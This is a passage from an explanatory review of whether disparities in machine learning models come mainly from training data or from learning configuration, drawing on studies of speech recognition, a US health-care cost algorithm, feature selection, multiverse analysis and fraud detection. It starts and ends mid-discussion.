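These are shares of the variation between models, not of the gap itself. Black speakers had the highest error rate at every level of compression, and changing the seed mostly changed the size of their disadvantage. The shares also depend on the range of compression tested.

Ordinary checks would not have revealed how much the error rate for Black speakers depended on the random seed. Across six seeds, the error rate on recordings similar to the training data varied by only 0.04 percentage points. For Black speakers in a separate test set, it varied by 4.68 points, which is 2.7 times the width of the confidence interval calculated from a single run. That interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of test recordings, but not the variation from retraining the model.

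More varied data reduced the effect of the seed. With 960 hours of speech, including harder recordings, the seed mattered more than compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. Quantity alone does not explain this, because the seed's effect had grown when the amount of clean speech increased from 100 to 460 hours.

For models trained on 460 hours, Ginjala and colleagues calculate that two systems trained once each must differ by more than 0.30 on the ethnicity measure before the gap exceeds what the seed alone could produce. They warn that this figure is rough because it rests on six runs, but it matters for any study that trains each configuration only once. Dooley and colleagues retrained their best face recognition models with three seeds, and the results for some of the published architectures varied widely between seeds. The spread among their original 355 runs therefore probably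 reflects some luck as well as design.

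## Choices that belong to both data and configuration

The experiments described so far changed either the data or the settings and kept the other fixed. Some choices, such as which column of a dataset to predict and which columns to use as features, belong to both, because the developer makes them but they change what the learning algorithm receives. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same experiments about which source explains more of the disparity, depending on whether they count these choices as data or as configuration.

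### A health program that predicted cost

The best-known case is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the program's inputs, scores and objective, which companies usually keep secret. The industry estimates that health systems apply programs of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

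The program gave each patient a risk score. It automatically selected patients in the top 3% and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them. The researchers studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Diagnoses can understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so the researchers also checked laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

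The program did not use race. It took the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. As a forecast of cost, it treated the two groups almost equally:

E[cost | score, Black] ≈ E[cost | score, white]

At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the same scores meant different levels of illness:

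E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, white]

The reason is that health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. If a white patient's care costs $10,000 and an equally ill Black patient's costs $8,199, even a perfect forecast of cost would rank the white patient first.

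Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and time off work, as well as to how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust their doctors.

### What happened when the target changed

The researchers trained three new models the same way on the same patients, each with a different target. The table shows who scored in the top 3% and what share of all patients' costs and active chronic conditions they accounted for.

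| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

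The study's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in the share of Black patients who would get extra help. That figure comes from a simulation, not from giving the algorithm a new target. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used patients' actual health, which a real program has to predict, so the figure measures the disparity and not what a repaired program would achieve.

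The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The sample, features and training process stayed the same.

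Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 26.9%.

More recent work suggests that developers can catch such a problem early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, applied a method called AEquity to the same choice between cost and illness. AEquity identified the less biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

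### Bad data or a bad design decision?

There is a good case for calling this bad data, because labels are part of the training data and unequal care had made cost a misleading label. Obermeyer and colleagues write that the solution is to "change the data we feed the algorithm" and that developers don't need a new way of fitting the model.

It could equally well be called bad design. The cost records were accurate, and the researchers could build the better label from health records the hospital already had. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision" in developing a predictive algorithm. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) lists this case under "model definition and design".

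The two answers use different meanings of "data". If data are what the learning algorithm receives, a new target changes the data, because the dataset D in M<sub>h</sub>(θ | D) includes the labels. The hyperparameters h do not change. If data are the records available to the developer, the data stayed the same and the developer made a different decision. The 84% reduction therefore supports the data-first view under the first definition and the opposing view under the second.

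The harm depended on both the unequal spending and the decision to predict cost, so the facts don't favour either definition. Predicting cost would not have put Black patients at this disadvantage if equally ill patients had received equally expensive care, and the difference in spending would have mattered much less if the program had predicted illness. Saying that the developer changed the target and kept the patients, features and training process is more informative than crediting the improvement to data or configuration.

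### More features or more records

The choice of features also belongs to both data and configuration. Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, compared the effects of adding features and adding training records. Larger feature sets improved fairness by an average of 38% (a relative improvement, not a change in the EOD) and made the models more accurate. Larger training samples did not improve fairness, and with too few features they could make it worse.

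The earlier example of short credit histories shows how a new feature can reduce discrimination when more records would not. A model that couldn't tell the groups apart refused all 1,000 of these applicants, although 430 of them repaid. Training it on ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change that. But suppose the bank adds rent payment history as a feature, and this identifies everyone who will repay. The model then approves all 430, and the EOD falls from 0.42 to zero.

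Researchers disagree about where this choice belongs. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey that Zhang and Harman co-wrote, discusses their experiment under data testing. Monjezi and colleagues define a configuration as a set of hyperparameter values together with a set of features, so in their notation the same choice is part of the configuration.

Extra features can also do harm if the target is wrong. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models on an artificial version of the hospital records that Obermeyer's team had released, keeping future cost as the target. One model had 150 features, including race, sex, age and past spending, and the other had only the 128 that described current health.

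The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic illnesses the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients, and both results held at every program size tested. Past spending helps predict future spending, but it also carries past differences in access to care into the score.

The researchers derived a rule for when to leave out a feature. Leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike in their other features, it is associated with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. This holds at least when the prediction depends linearly on that feature.

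Their main example compares two people with the same number of past arrests. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where a given number of offences leads to more arrests. That person has probably committed fewer offences and, if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, is less likely to offend again. But they may be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests would raise their risk score because of the neighbourhood, when the neighbourhood is a reason to lower it.

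Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also examined 25,918 real felony arrests. Nobody knows which of the people arrested later committed crimes without being caught, so the researchers had to simulate true offending. Whether the neighbourhood improved or worsened the predictions depended on the relationship they assumed.

This is compatible with Zhang and Harman's result. Standard fairness datasets contain only recorded outcomes, so a study that uses them can show that extra features bring predictions closer to the records for both groups, but not whether they bring predictions closer to the truth. The best set of features therefore depends on the target, and choosing the target is itself a matter of both data and configuration.

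### Preparing the records

Developers also standardise numbers, turn categories into codes, and add or remove records to balance the groups. Monjezi and colleagues summarise a study in which Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan (2021) added or removed one such step at a time. Selecting a subset of features often increased unfairness, but the effect depended on the selection method.

Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019), in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, ran similar tests with decision trees and random forests on the Adult and German Credit data. One of their comparisons shows how a technical choice can change who is in the dataset. They encoded the categories in Adult either as whole numbers or as sets of yes-or-no columns. The yes-or-no version kept all 32,561 training records because it could represent a missing value by setting every column in a set to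 zero. For the whole-number version, they dropped the 2,399 people with missing values. Any difference in results between the two versions could therefore come from the encoding or from dropping those people.

Removing the protected attribute usually made predictions more equal. Most exceptions occurred when the researchers had also balanced the training data to contain equal numbers of high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women. The labels in this set showed no disparity on any of the study's three measures, but the models' predictions were still unequal.

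Valentim and colleagues attribute the remaining inequality to proxies for the protected attribute. It could also come from their measures, which compare how often each group receives the favourable prediction. If the researchers balanced only the training records, as seems likely, even a model that classified everyone in the Adult test set correctly would have shown a gap of about 20 percentage points, because a larger share of men than women have high incomes. The result shows that balancing the training data does not equalise predictions, but it does not show that the models discriminated through proxies.

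### When a neighbouring dataset reverses the advice

Monjezi and colleagues tested advice about features the same way they tested hyperparameters, on pairs of artificial datasets generated from slightly different causal graphs. They used several automatic selection methods, including SelectKBest, which keeps a fixed number of the features most strongly associated with the label, and SelectFpr, which keeps every feature whose association with the label passes a significance test. They also tried removing only the protected attribute.

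The table gives their results for logistic regression. Each pair of numbers shows how much the EOD changed in two neighbouring datasets, and a positive number means the disparity grew.

| Dataset | SelectKBest | SelectFpr | Protected attribute removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | +0.23; −0.08 | +0.10; −0.01 | −0.01; −0.47 |
| COMPAS | +0.06; −0.04 | +0.05; −0.03 | −0.02; −0.12 |
| Bank Marketing | +0.29; −0.01 | +0.06; −0.01 | 0.00; −0.36 |
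| Law School | +0.05; −0.03 | 0.00; 0.00 | −0.04; −0.10 |
| Student | +0.01; −0.02 | +0.03; −0.02 | −0.02; −0.05 |
| Heart disease | +0.10; −0.14 | +0.10; −0.14 | −0.18; −0.55 |

The clearest reversal is in the Adult dataset. SelectKBest raised the EOD by 0.23 in one version of the dataset and lowered it by 0.08 in another whose graph differs by a single arrow, while accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. The developer's choice was the same in both versions, so the data determined whether that choice made the results more or less fair.

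The researchers consider SelectFpr more robust than the other methods. On the Law School data, it changed nothing, perhaps because nearly every feature passed the test. On the heart disease data, its effect varied as much as SelectKBest's.

The evidence on removing the protected attribute is less clear, because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, removing sex from Adult lowered the EOD by 0.13 in one version and raised it by 0.09 in another. The table shows reductions of 0.01 and 0.47 for logistic regression, and no increase on any of the six datasets. For support vector machines, the table does show some cases where the effect changes direction between versions. The largest is on Bank Marketing, where removing age raised the EOD by 0.08 in one version and lowered it by 0.02 in the other.

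The largest reductions may not be improvements either. Removing sex from Adult lowered the EOD by 0.47, but the F1 score also fell by 0.65. F1 combines the share of favourable predictions that are correct with the share of qualified people the model identifies, so a drop that large suggests that the model stopped predicting high incomes for almost anyone. In another test, where the researchers changed how common the favourable label was, removing sex from Adult raised the EOD by 0.24 in one version and lowered it by 0.26 in the other. The effect can therefore change direction, but the paper's figures are too inconsistent to show by how much.

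The effects were much smaller on the original datasets, where no feature selection method changed the EOD by more than 0.05. Monjezi and colleagues take this as a reason to test on neighbouring datasets, since the originals make the advice look safer than it is. But their method searches for large reversals, so the small effects on the originals may also mean that such reversals are rare.

### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

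The philosopher Stinson argues that algorithms themselves can be biased, and that much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "algorithm". In the narrow sense, an algorithm is a piece of mathematics or logic, and calling it racist sounds absurd. In the broad sense, it is a whole decision system in its social setting, such as a police force's use of face recognition, and few people would deny that such a system can discriminate.

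Stinson uses a middle sense, common in computer science, in which an algorithm is a set of rules for a specific task. The same rules can then be fair for one task and unfair for another. Alphabetical order is harmless for sorting people into lines at a conference registration desk, but can harm people when it decides who gets something scarce, as it did when Toronto-area schools ran short of teachers and many Chinese-Canadian pupils started late.

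A defender of the data-first view can reply that alphabetical order caused a racial disparity only because surname initials differ between racial groups. Stinson gives figures from the 2000 US census, in which 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. If every group had the same mix of initials, the rule would have delayed them all equally.

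Stinson answers that nobody can "fix" such data. The schools had recorded the names correctly, and forcing new surnames on people would violate their rights. This is a strong reply to LeCun's suggestion that a different dataset would solve the problem, because in this case only the rule can change.

The argument is weaker as a claim about causes. The schools could change the rule but not the names, which shows where a remedy must come from, not which of the two contributed more to the disparity. The shortage of teachers was also necessary, since without it no pupil would have had to wait. If the schools had assigned pupils to classes at random, just as many would have waited, but the delay would not have fallen so heavily on one ethnic group.

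Alphabetical order is also a fixed rule with no training, so it can't show how a learning algorithm behaves. Stinson's example of k-means, a standard method of grouping records, comes closer. K-means places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each record to its nearest centre.

Suppose a county uses k-means to place two clinics along a road, with 500 people living at kilometre 0, 500 at kilometre 10 and a minority of 10 people at kilometre 40. K-means puts the clinics at kilometre 0 and near kilometre 10.6, so the minority has to travel about 29 kilometres. Stinson cites a modified version by Ghadiri and colleagues (2021) that gives each group its own centre in cases like this, which would put the clinics at kilometres 5 and 40. Both versions use the same correct addresses and differ only in their objective. Someone who blames the data can again point out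 that the result depends on where people live, but the county can't correct that either.

Stinson also discusses the British school grades of 2020, when final exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and a model adjusted teachers' grades. If a school had never had a pupil with the top grade, the model could not award one, however good the pupil's own record. On average, grades fell for pupils at state schools in poor neighbourhoods and rose for those at private schools. Stinson accepts the exam records and the decision to use them, but objects to how closely the model tied each pupil to the school's past results. Those past results are training data, so this case also depends on both data and configuration.

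### An older classification, and the question of blame

Friedman and Nissenbaum, whose 1996 definition of unfair discrimination Stinson adopts, sorted bias in computer systems by its source. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who design the system. Technical bias comes from the design itself, for example when a small screen hides some of the options or a programmer turns a vague concept into an imperfect formula. Emergent bias appears once the system is in use, often because the users differ from those the designers expected.

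Stinson finds these categories too coarse for recent cases. Street Bump, a phone app, detected bumps in the road and reported them to the office that allocates repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so sent more reports. The case fits all three categories, because the inequality existed before the app, the app depended on particular technology, and its designers misjudged who would use it. The health program also fits more than one, because unequal care was a preexisting bias and using cost to represent need was a technical one.

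Stinson proposes separating where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Possible locations include the choice of problem, data collection, algorithm design, model building and use. Stinson places YouTube's decision to optimise for watch time and clicks, instead of user satisfaction, under algorithm design. By the same reasoning, the health program's cost target also belongs under algorithm design, although Obermeyer and colleagues describe the remedy as a change to the data.

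Placing the problem in the data or in the configuration would not settle whether the manufacturer was to blame. Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have known about. Nothing in the study suggests that the manufacturer knew of the risk. It had followed standard industry practice, and it helped to test a new target after the researchers contacted it. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spend less on Black patients with the same needs, which makes it harder to argue that the manufacturer could not have foreseen the problem.

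## Experiments that vary data and model building together

An experiment that changes only the data, or only the settings, can't show which of them matters more. A few researchers have varied the data together with some part of model building, or varied many building steps at once.

### Engineers with good and bad data

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked whether biased predictions come from biased data or biased programmers. They had about 400 machine learning engineers predict people's maths performance from the biographical details on a job application. About four-fifths of the engineers were in a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. The training data came from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills.

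The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

- training data with realistic sample selection problems
- training data without those problems
- the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the flawed data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for sample selection

The experiment also varied the incentives within each condition. According to the trial registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), students had to pass one of two accuracy thresholds and could earn one of two levels of extra credit.

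Each engineer's program predicted the maths test scores of the same 20,000 people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. These people had taken the test, so the researchers could compare every prediction with the true score. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, to check whether gender alone changed the prediction.

Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. They also found that a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when their data were good. They attributed this to good data making each additional hour of work more productive. Their four-page summary doesn't report how much bias fell, so it ranks the causes without showing how large either effect was.

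The engineers' own characteristics seemed to matter little. Women, members of minorities and people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased code. The evidence on minorities is thin because only about 20 of the engineers (about 5%) were Black or Latino.

Teams of men and women could still help, because the prediction errors of models built by two men were more alike than those of models built by a man and a woman. If two models' errors each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the average of the errors has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging would therefore remove 10% of the variance if ρ were 0.8, and 40% if it were 0.2.

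The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. The technical paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it. But most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

This experiment compares data with programmers rather than with learning configuration. The reminder and the incentives changed what engineers knew and wanted, but the engineers still chose their own algorithms and settings. An engineer with no prejudice can pick a minimum leaf size that harms a small group, so the finding that programmers' attitudes matter little provides almost no evidence about settings. The technical paper came closest to changing the configuration, because correcting for sample selection can mean giving some records more weight during training. A more direct test would compare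 the bias of programs whose engineers had identical data, but the summary does not report how much that bias varied.

Klein (2020) describes the findings less starkly in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, written after a talk by Cowgill. In this account, more of the bias came from the data, but programmers mattered too, because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another.

### Why better sampling helped these engineers

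The result seems to conflict with that of Ceccon and colleagues, who removed most of a group's records and usually saw little change. The results probably differ because Ceccon and colleagues removed records at random, while the flawed sample in the engineers' experiment was selective. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua describe that sample as a "dataset of convenience" that was biased against women and contained people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths.

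A selective sample can distort a model more than a much smaller random one, as in the earlier loan example, where half of group B's qualified applicants were missing from the records. The engineers' programs could also use gender directly, whereas the models in Ceccon's experiment did not receive the protected attribute.

Adding records does not always fix such a problem. A hiring study, *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), varied how unequal the outcomes were in the training data by adding real or synthetic records of successful minority applicants. The inequality in the model's selections rose and fell linearly with the inequality in the data, but removing the inequality from the data reduced it only slightly in the model and tended to lower accuracy.

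One possible explanation is that the extra records changed the number of successful minority applicants in the training data, but not the information about each applicant in the questionnaires and interview transcripts. The study used a limited set of features from one organisation, so the slope may differ elsewhere.

### How functional analysis of variance works

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, varied the model-building steps using multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every combination of a set of reasonable choices to see how much the result depends on them. They then used functional analysis of variance to divide the variation in the result among the choices and their interactions.

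Suppose the bank trains four models with two cut-offs and two minimum leaf sizes, and gets these EODs:

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Small leaves | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Large leaves | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The average EOD is 0.20. Models with the low cut-off average 0.10 and those with the high one average 0.30, so the cut-off moves the EOD by 0.10 in either direction. This is the cut-off's main effect, with a variance of 0.10² = 0.01. The leaf size has the same main effect.

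If the two choices simply added up, the four EODs would be 0, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40. Each actual value differs from that by 0.05. This remainder is the interaction, and its variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The three parts add up to the total variance:

0.0225 = 0.01 (cut-off) + 0.01 (leaf size) + 0.0025 (interaction)

Each choice on its own therefore accounts for 44% of the variation and the interaction for 11%. With nine choices, the same procedure splits the variation into 2⁹ − 1 = 511 parts.

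These shares do not depend on the average EOD of 0.20. If all four EODs were 0.30 higher, perhaps because of worse data, the shares would be the same. The method explains why the models' EODs differ, but not the disparity the models have in common.

### 61,440 models from one census dataset

Simson and colleagues used American census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions:

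| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Features to leave out | None, race, sex, or both |
| Racial groups to leave out of training | None, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" |
| Continuous numbers | Scaled or unscaled |
| Age | As recorded, in ten-year bands, or in three or four equal-sized groups |
| Income | As recorded, in $10,000 bands, or in three or four equal-sized groups |
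| Ordered categories | Yes-or-no columns or whole numbers |
| Algorithm | Logistic regression, random forest, gradient boosting, or elastic net |
| Split into training and test records | Random, or balanced by outcome, race, or both |
| Cut-off | A score of 0.5, or a cut-off that classes the lowest 10% or 25% as uninsured |

Only the algorithm and the cut-off clearly belong to the learning configuration alone. The researchers kept each algorithm's default hyperparameters.

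The measure of disparity was the equalized odds difference, the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. With more than two racial groups, it was the largest gap between any two of them. Disparity ranged from 0 to 1, the whole possible range, while accuracy ranged from 41.9% to 72.2%. Accuracy and disparity were only weakly correlated, at 0.19.

| Decision or interaction | Share of the variation |
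|---|---|
| How to split the records | 37.5% |
| Split combined with cut-off | 31.3% |
| Cut-off | 8.1% |
| Largest of the other effects | 0.8% |

The algorithm appears among the ten largest effects only in interactions, each of which accounts for less than 1%. Leaving racial groups out of training is not among the ten, although the most drastic option discarded 27% of the records. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that removing a group often changes little.

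The large effect of the split is surprising, since balancing it barely changes the training data. The cut-off that classed the lowest 10% as uninsured produced the least fair models when the researchers balanced the split by outcome, but the fairest models on average with any other split.

Very small groups may explain this. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the records, or three people in a test set of 30,000. If only one of them has public insurance, the group's true positive rate must be either 0 or 1, and the split determines who that person is. A model that classifies 90% of people as publicly insured will have a high true positive rate for the large groups, perhaps 0.95. The gap is then 0.95 if that one person is among the lowest-scoring 10%, and 0.05 otherwise.

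Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds and found a similar spread and similar shares, so the split mattered every time. But the results would look the same if a different kind of split happened to do badly each time, so much of the range from 0 to 1 may still depend on the test results of a handful of people.

Shares of variation can also be very uncertain when they are estimated from few models. In Ginjala and colleagues' speech recognition experiment, the gap between ethnic groups varied 2.8 times as much with the random seed as with compression, but the interval around that ratio was 1.2 to 11.4.

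### A problem with the calculation

Simson and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the disparity from the decisions, then calculated the shares from the forest's predictions rather than directly from the 61,440 results. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) later showed that this step can rank decisions wrongly.

Their example has three yes-or-no decisions, which give eight models. Changing either of the first two always moves accuracy by five percentage points, up or down depending on the other. Changing the third always moves it by four points in the same direction. The first two should therefore rank higher, but functional analysis of variance gave the third an importance of 0.63 and the others about 0.36 each, even with interactions included. Each tree in the method's random forest learns from a random sample of the models and predicts close to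 the average accuracy for the rest, so the forest underestimates the interaction.

The researchers propose a method called DECIDE, which does not need a forest. It compares models that differ in only one decision, calculates the variance of their results, then averages these variances. For the bank's cut-off, the variance is 0.0025 with small leaves and 0.0225 with large ones. The average, 0.0125, equals the cut-off's main effect plus the interaction.

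Eight models are very few for a forest to learn from, so the error in the 2024 study is probably much smaller. In two of the real examples, with 210 and 1,728 analyses, the two methods ranked the decisions very similarly when both included interactions. If the forest understated interactions in the census study, the true share for the split combined with the cut-off would be higher than 31.3%.

Averages can also hide a rare but serious failure. In another artificial example, with twelve decisions and 4,096 models, one decision lowers accuracy by 30 points, but only when six others are set in a particular way. That decision has the smallest average effect of the twelve but the largest worst-case effect. This matters for fairness because a developer who deploys one model can happen to choose the combination that fails.

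### One model, 28 scores

Simson and colleagues also tested how far the disparity score could change without any change to the model. They varied three decisions about evaluation:

- whether to compare all racial groups with one another or only white people with everyone else
- whether to drop from the test data the groups that the developer had dropped from training
- whether to test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or people who had not served in the military

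These choices give 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.8% they were 1 and 0. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the original evaluation but a perfect zero under other choices. Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of such choices "fairness hacking".

Small groups probably account for much of this spread too. Combining all minorities into one group hides a disparity that affects only one of them, but it also removes noise from groups with few members. Testing only on San Francisco makes small groups even smaller. A low score could therefore mean that the evaluation hid a real disparity or that it avoided a spurious one.

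Two studies can report different sizes for a disparity even if they use the same data and model. Comparing the effects of data and configuration therefore requires a fixed evaluation and groups large enough to measure.

### Different faults in the data, different algorithms

In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested whether the best algorithm changes with the fault in the data. The census experiment could not test this because it used one dataset. They used more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained models on the first six months of applications and tested them on the last two.

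To control exactly how the data were biased, the researchers added an artificial protected attribute that assigned every applicant to group A or B and, in some tests, two more artificial features. They created ten versions of the data for each fault and trained six algorithms with 50 hyperparameter configurations each, with and without access to the attribute. They set the cut-off so that each model wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate applicants overall.

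Here a positive prediction means suspected fraud, so a false positive is a legitimate applicant whom the bank turns away.

| Fault in the data | Typical result |
|---|---|
| One group makes up 90% or 99% of applicants | Fair on average, but results vary widely between versions |
| Fraud is two or four times as common in A | More false positives in A, but fewer missed frauds |
| Fraud is equally common but easier to recognise in B | More false positives and more missed frauds in A |
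| False fraud labels make A's fraud rate appear double | More false positives in A, with a wider gap than when the rate really is double |
| A's fraud rate is double, but false labels hide the difference | Roughly equal error rates |

The first row is consistent with Ceccon and colleagues' conclusion that a group's size alone does little systematic harm. The wide variation is unsurprising with so few fraud cases. If the test period had 125,000 applications and the smaller group made up 1% of them, that group would include only about 12 frauds.

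The second row follows partly from arithmetic. If p is a group's fraud rate, PPV the share of flagged applicants who are fraudulent and FNR the share of frauds the model misses, then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Suppose the fraud rate is 2% in group A and 1% in group B. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, legitimate applicants in A are about twice as likely to be turned away, whichever algorithm the bank uses. A different algorithm or cut-off can reduce that gap only by making the groups differ in PPV or FNR. In the tests where fraud was four times as common in A, every algorithm had a higher false positive rate for A, but the size of the gap varied by algorithm.

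The effect of the choice of algorithm was less predictable when the fault changed. Random forests were the fairest models when group membership was directly linked to fraud, but the least fair and most volatile when fraud was equally common across groups and easier to recognise in group B. A developer who had chosen random forests for their fairness on one dataset could have made discrimination worse on another.

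The same was true of withholding the protected attribute, which on its own balanced error rates when the groups differed only in how common fraud was. When fraud was harder to recognise in group A, withholding the attribute widened the gap in false positives, probably because the model then applied a pattern to group A that worked only for group B. Withholding the attribute may also work better in this experiment than in practice, because the artificial groups had few of the proxies that real groups have.

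Pombal and colleagues conclude that unfairness comes from the interaction between data and models, not from separate contributions by each. The ranking of algorithms changed with the data, which supports the claim that the two interact, but the results do not show how much the data and the models each contribute. The researchers plotted only the configuration that caught the most fraud for each version of the data, so the plots leave out most of the effect of hyperparameters. The researchers also chose the sizes of the faults, and a larger fault would have made the data look more important.

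### Newer comparisons

*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) shows how much the severity of a data fault can matter. It reports tests of ordinary training and four alternative methods on face photographs with two levels of label bias. The table gives the gap between groups on the paper's EO measure.

| Training method | Label bias of 0.2 | Label bias of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
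| Ordinary training | 0.088 | 0.291 |
| FairBatch | 0.123 | 0.294 |
| FERM | 0.095 | 0.296 |
| BLO | 0.154 | 0.286 |
| BADS | 0.141 | 0.303 |

Doubling the label bias increased the gap by between 0.13 and 0.20, depending on the method. The gap varied between methods by at most 0.07 at the lower level of bias and by less than 0.02 at the higher level. Within this range, the data clearly mattered more than the training method. But the training method is only a small part of what a developer can change, and it would probably have mattered more than the data if the comparison had been between label bias of 0.20 and 0.22.

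*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports experiments that changed how common the outcome was in each group's training data. The choice of method generally mattered more than the random seed, except on a dataset with only 400 test records, where the seed affected some fairness measures about as much as the method did.

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of datasets. They created 136 test cases by pairing 44 tabular datasets with different protected attributes. For each case, they ran logistic regression and seven methods of reducing disparity on five splits of the data, training 5,440 models in total. Many of the methods changed the results by no more than 0.01, and no method was consistently best.

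The paper shows that a method's effect depends on the dataset, but real datasets differ in many ways at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the reason. Despite its title, the paper does not test whether bias begins with data.

Simson and colleagues looked for likely reasons by training random forests to predict each method's effect from the dataset's properties. The strength of the proxies mattered for all the methods, while differences between the groups' recorded outcomes mattered a great deal for some and hardly at all for others.

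## How a disparity can be divided between data and configuration

None of these experiments gives a general figure for how much of a disparity comes from the data. Better-controlled experiments alone would not produce one, because people mean different things by "main source", and because the data and the configuration depend on each other, so there is no natural way to divide the disparity between them.

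### Four meanings of "main source"

Courts had to divide an outcome between its causes before computer scientists did. When a manufacturer and a careless user both contribute to an accident, some American states ask the jury to compare how much each contributed. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld (1992) argues that the statement "A was a more important cause of C than was B" has several mutually inconsistent meanings. He does not accept the common view that such statements are nonsense when both causes were necessary.

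"Main source of discrimination" can mean at least four things. One is where the inequality originates. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a university that is hostile to female students and uses its own records to predict which applicants will succeed. It concludes that the problem is the skewed data, not what the algorithm does with them. But the inequality began before the data, with how the university treated women.

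"Main source" can also mean the factor that changes the measured disparity most. Most experiments test this, and their results depend on how much the researchers vary each factor.

For a developer, the main source of discrimination may be whatever is easiest to change. The Toronto-area schools, for example, could change the alphabetical rule but not their pupils' surnames. Hooker also argues for changing a model's design largely because it is easier than changing its data.

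Finally, the phrase can refer to whoever is responsible for the harm, and responsibility need not depend on the size of the effect. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a British case about mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The claimant was exposed to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. The exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%, but the UK Supreme Court assigned it full responsibility.

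The source of a disparity can differ from the easiest way to reduce it, as in the health program that predicted cost. The inequality originated in unequal care, but changing what the program predicted removed 84% of the measured excess in illness and was far easier than equalising care across the country. The manufacturer had chosen the prediction target, so it may also be answerable for the result.

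### The strongest argument for data

Suppose groups A and B have exactly the same distribution of features and outcomes. The features then carry no information about group membership, so there are no proxies. If f(x) is the probability that the model approves someone with features x, and the model does not receive the protected attribute, then:

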